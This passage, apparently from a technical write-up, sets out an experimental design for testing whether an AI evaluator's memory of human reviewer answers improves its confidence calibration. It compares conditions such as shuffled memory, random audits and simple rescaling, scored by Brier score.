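|---|---|---|
| No learning | 400 chosen by the trigger | Only the current case |
| Memory | 400 chosen by the trigger | The evaluator's memory |
| Shuffled memory | 400 chosen by the trigger | The memory, but with answers swapped between cases |
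| Memory with audits | 320 chosen by the trigger, 80 at random | The evaluator's memory |
| Rescaling | The same 400 as in memory with audits | Only a weighted correction to the stated confidence |

The evaluator would judge all 1,000 test cases before the first answer and again after 100, 200 and 400 answers, each time stating the probability that most reviewers agree with each verdict. The main measure would be the Brier score. The developer would also report accuracy, calibration error and how often a correct verdict gets more confidence than a wrong one.

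These results should be reported separately for cases the original trigger would have sent for review and cases it would have let through. The groups must stay fixed even if the evaluator's confidence changes, because cases moving between them would blur the comparison. If the confident group has 800 test cases and 80% of the verdicts are right, the standard error of that accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a fall in overconfidence from 10 points to 5 would be detectable. Each condition should be run about 20 times with the cases in different orders, because luck greatly affected the greedy rule.

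The loop would pass only if memory beat both no learning and shuffled memory on the confident group. If shuffled answers did just as well, the content of the answers wouldn't explain the improvement. If memory helped only on cases like those the trigger sends, the developer would need random audits. If rescaling gave the same Brier score as memory with audits, that simple correction would be enough, and the developer could avoid the risk of storing a wrong answer.

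A replay can't test open-ended questions properly, because the stored comments aren't replies to the questions that the evaluator would write. To test them, the developer would have to rerun two conditions, the best one and the one without learning, with operators answering live, and keep the same 1,000 test cases out of memory.
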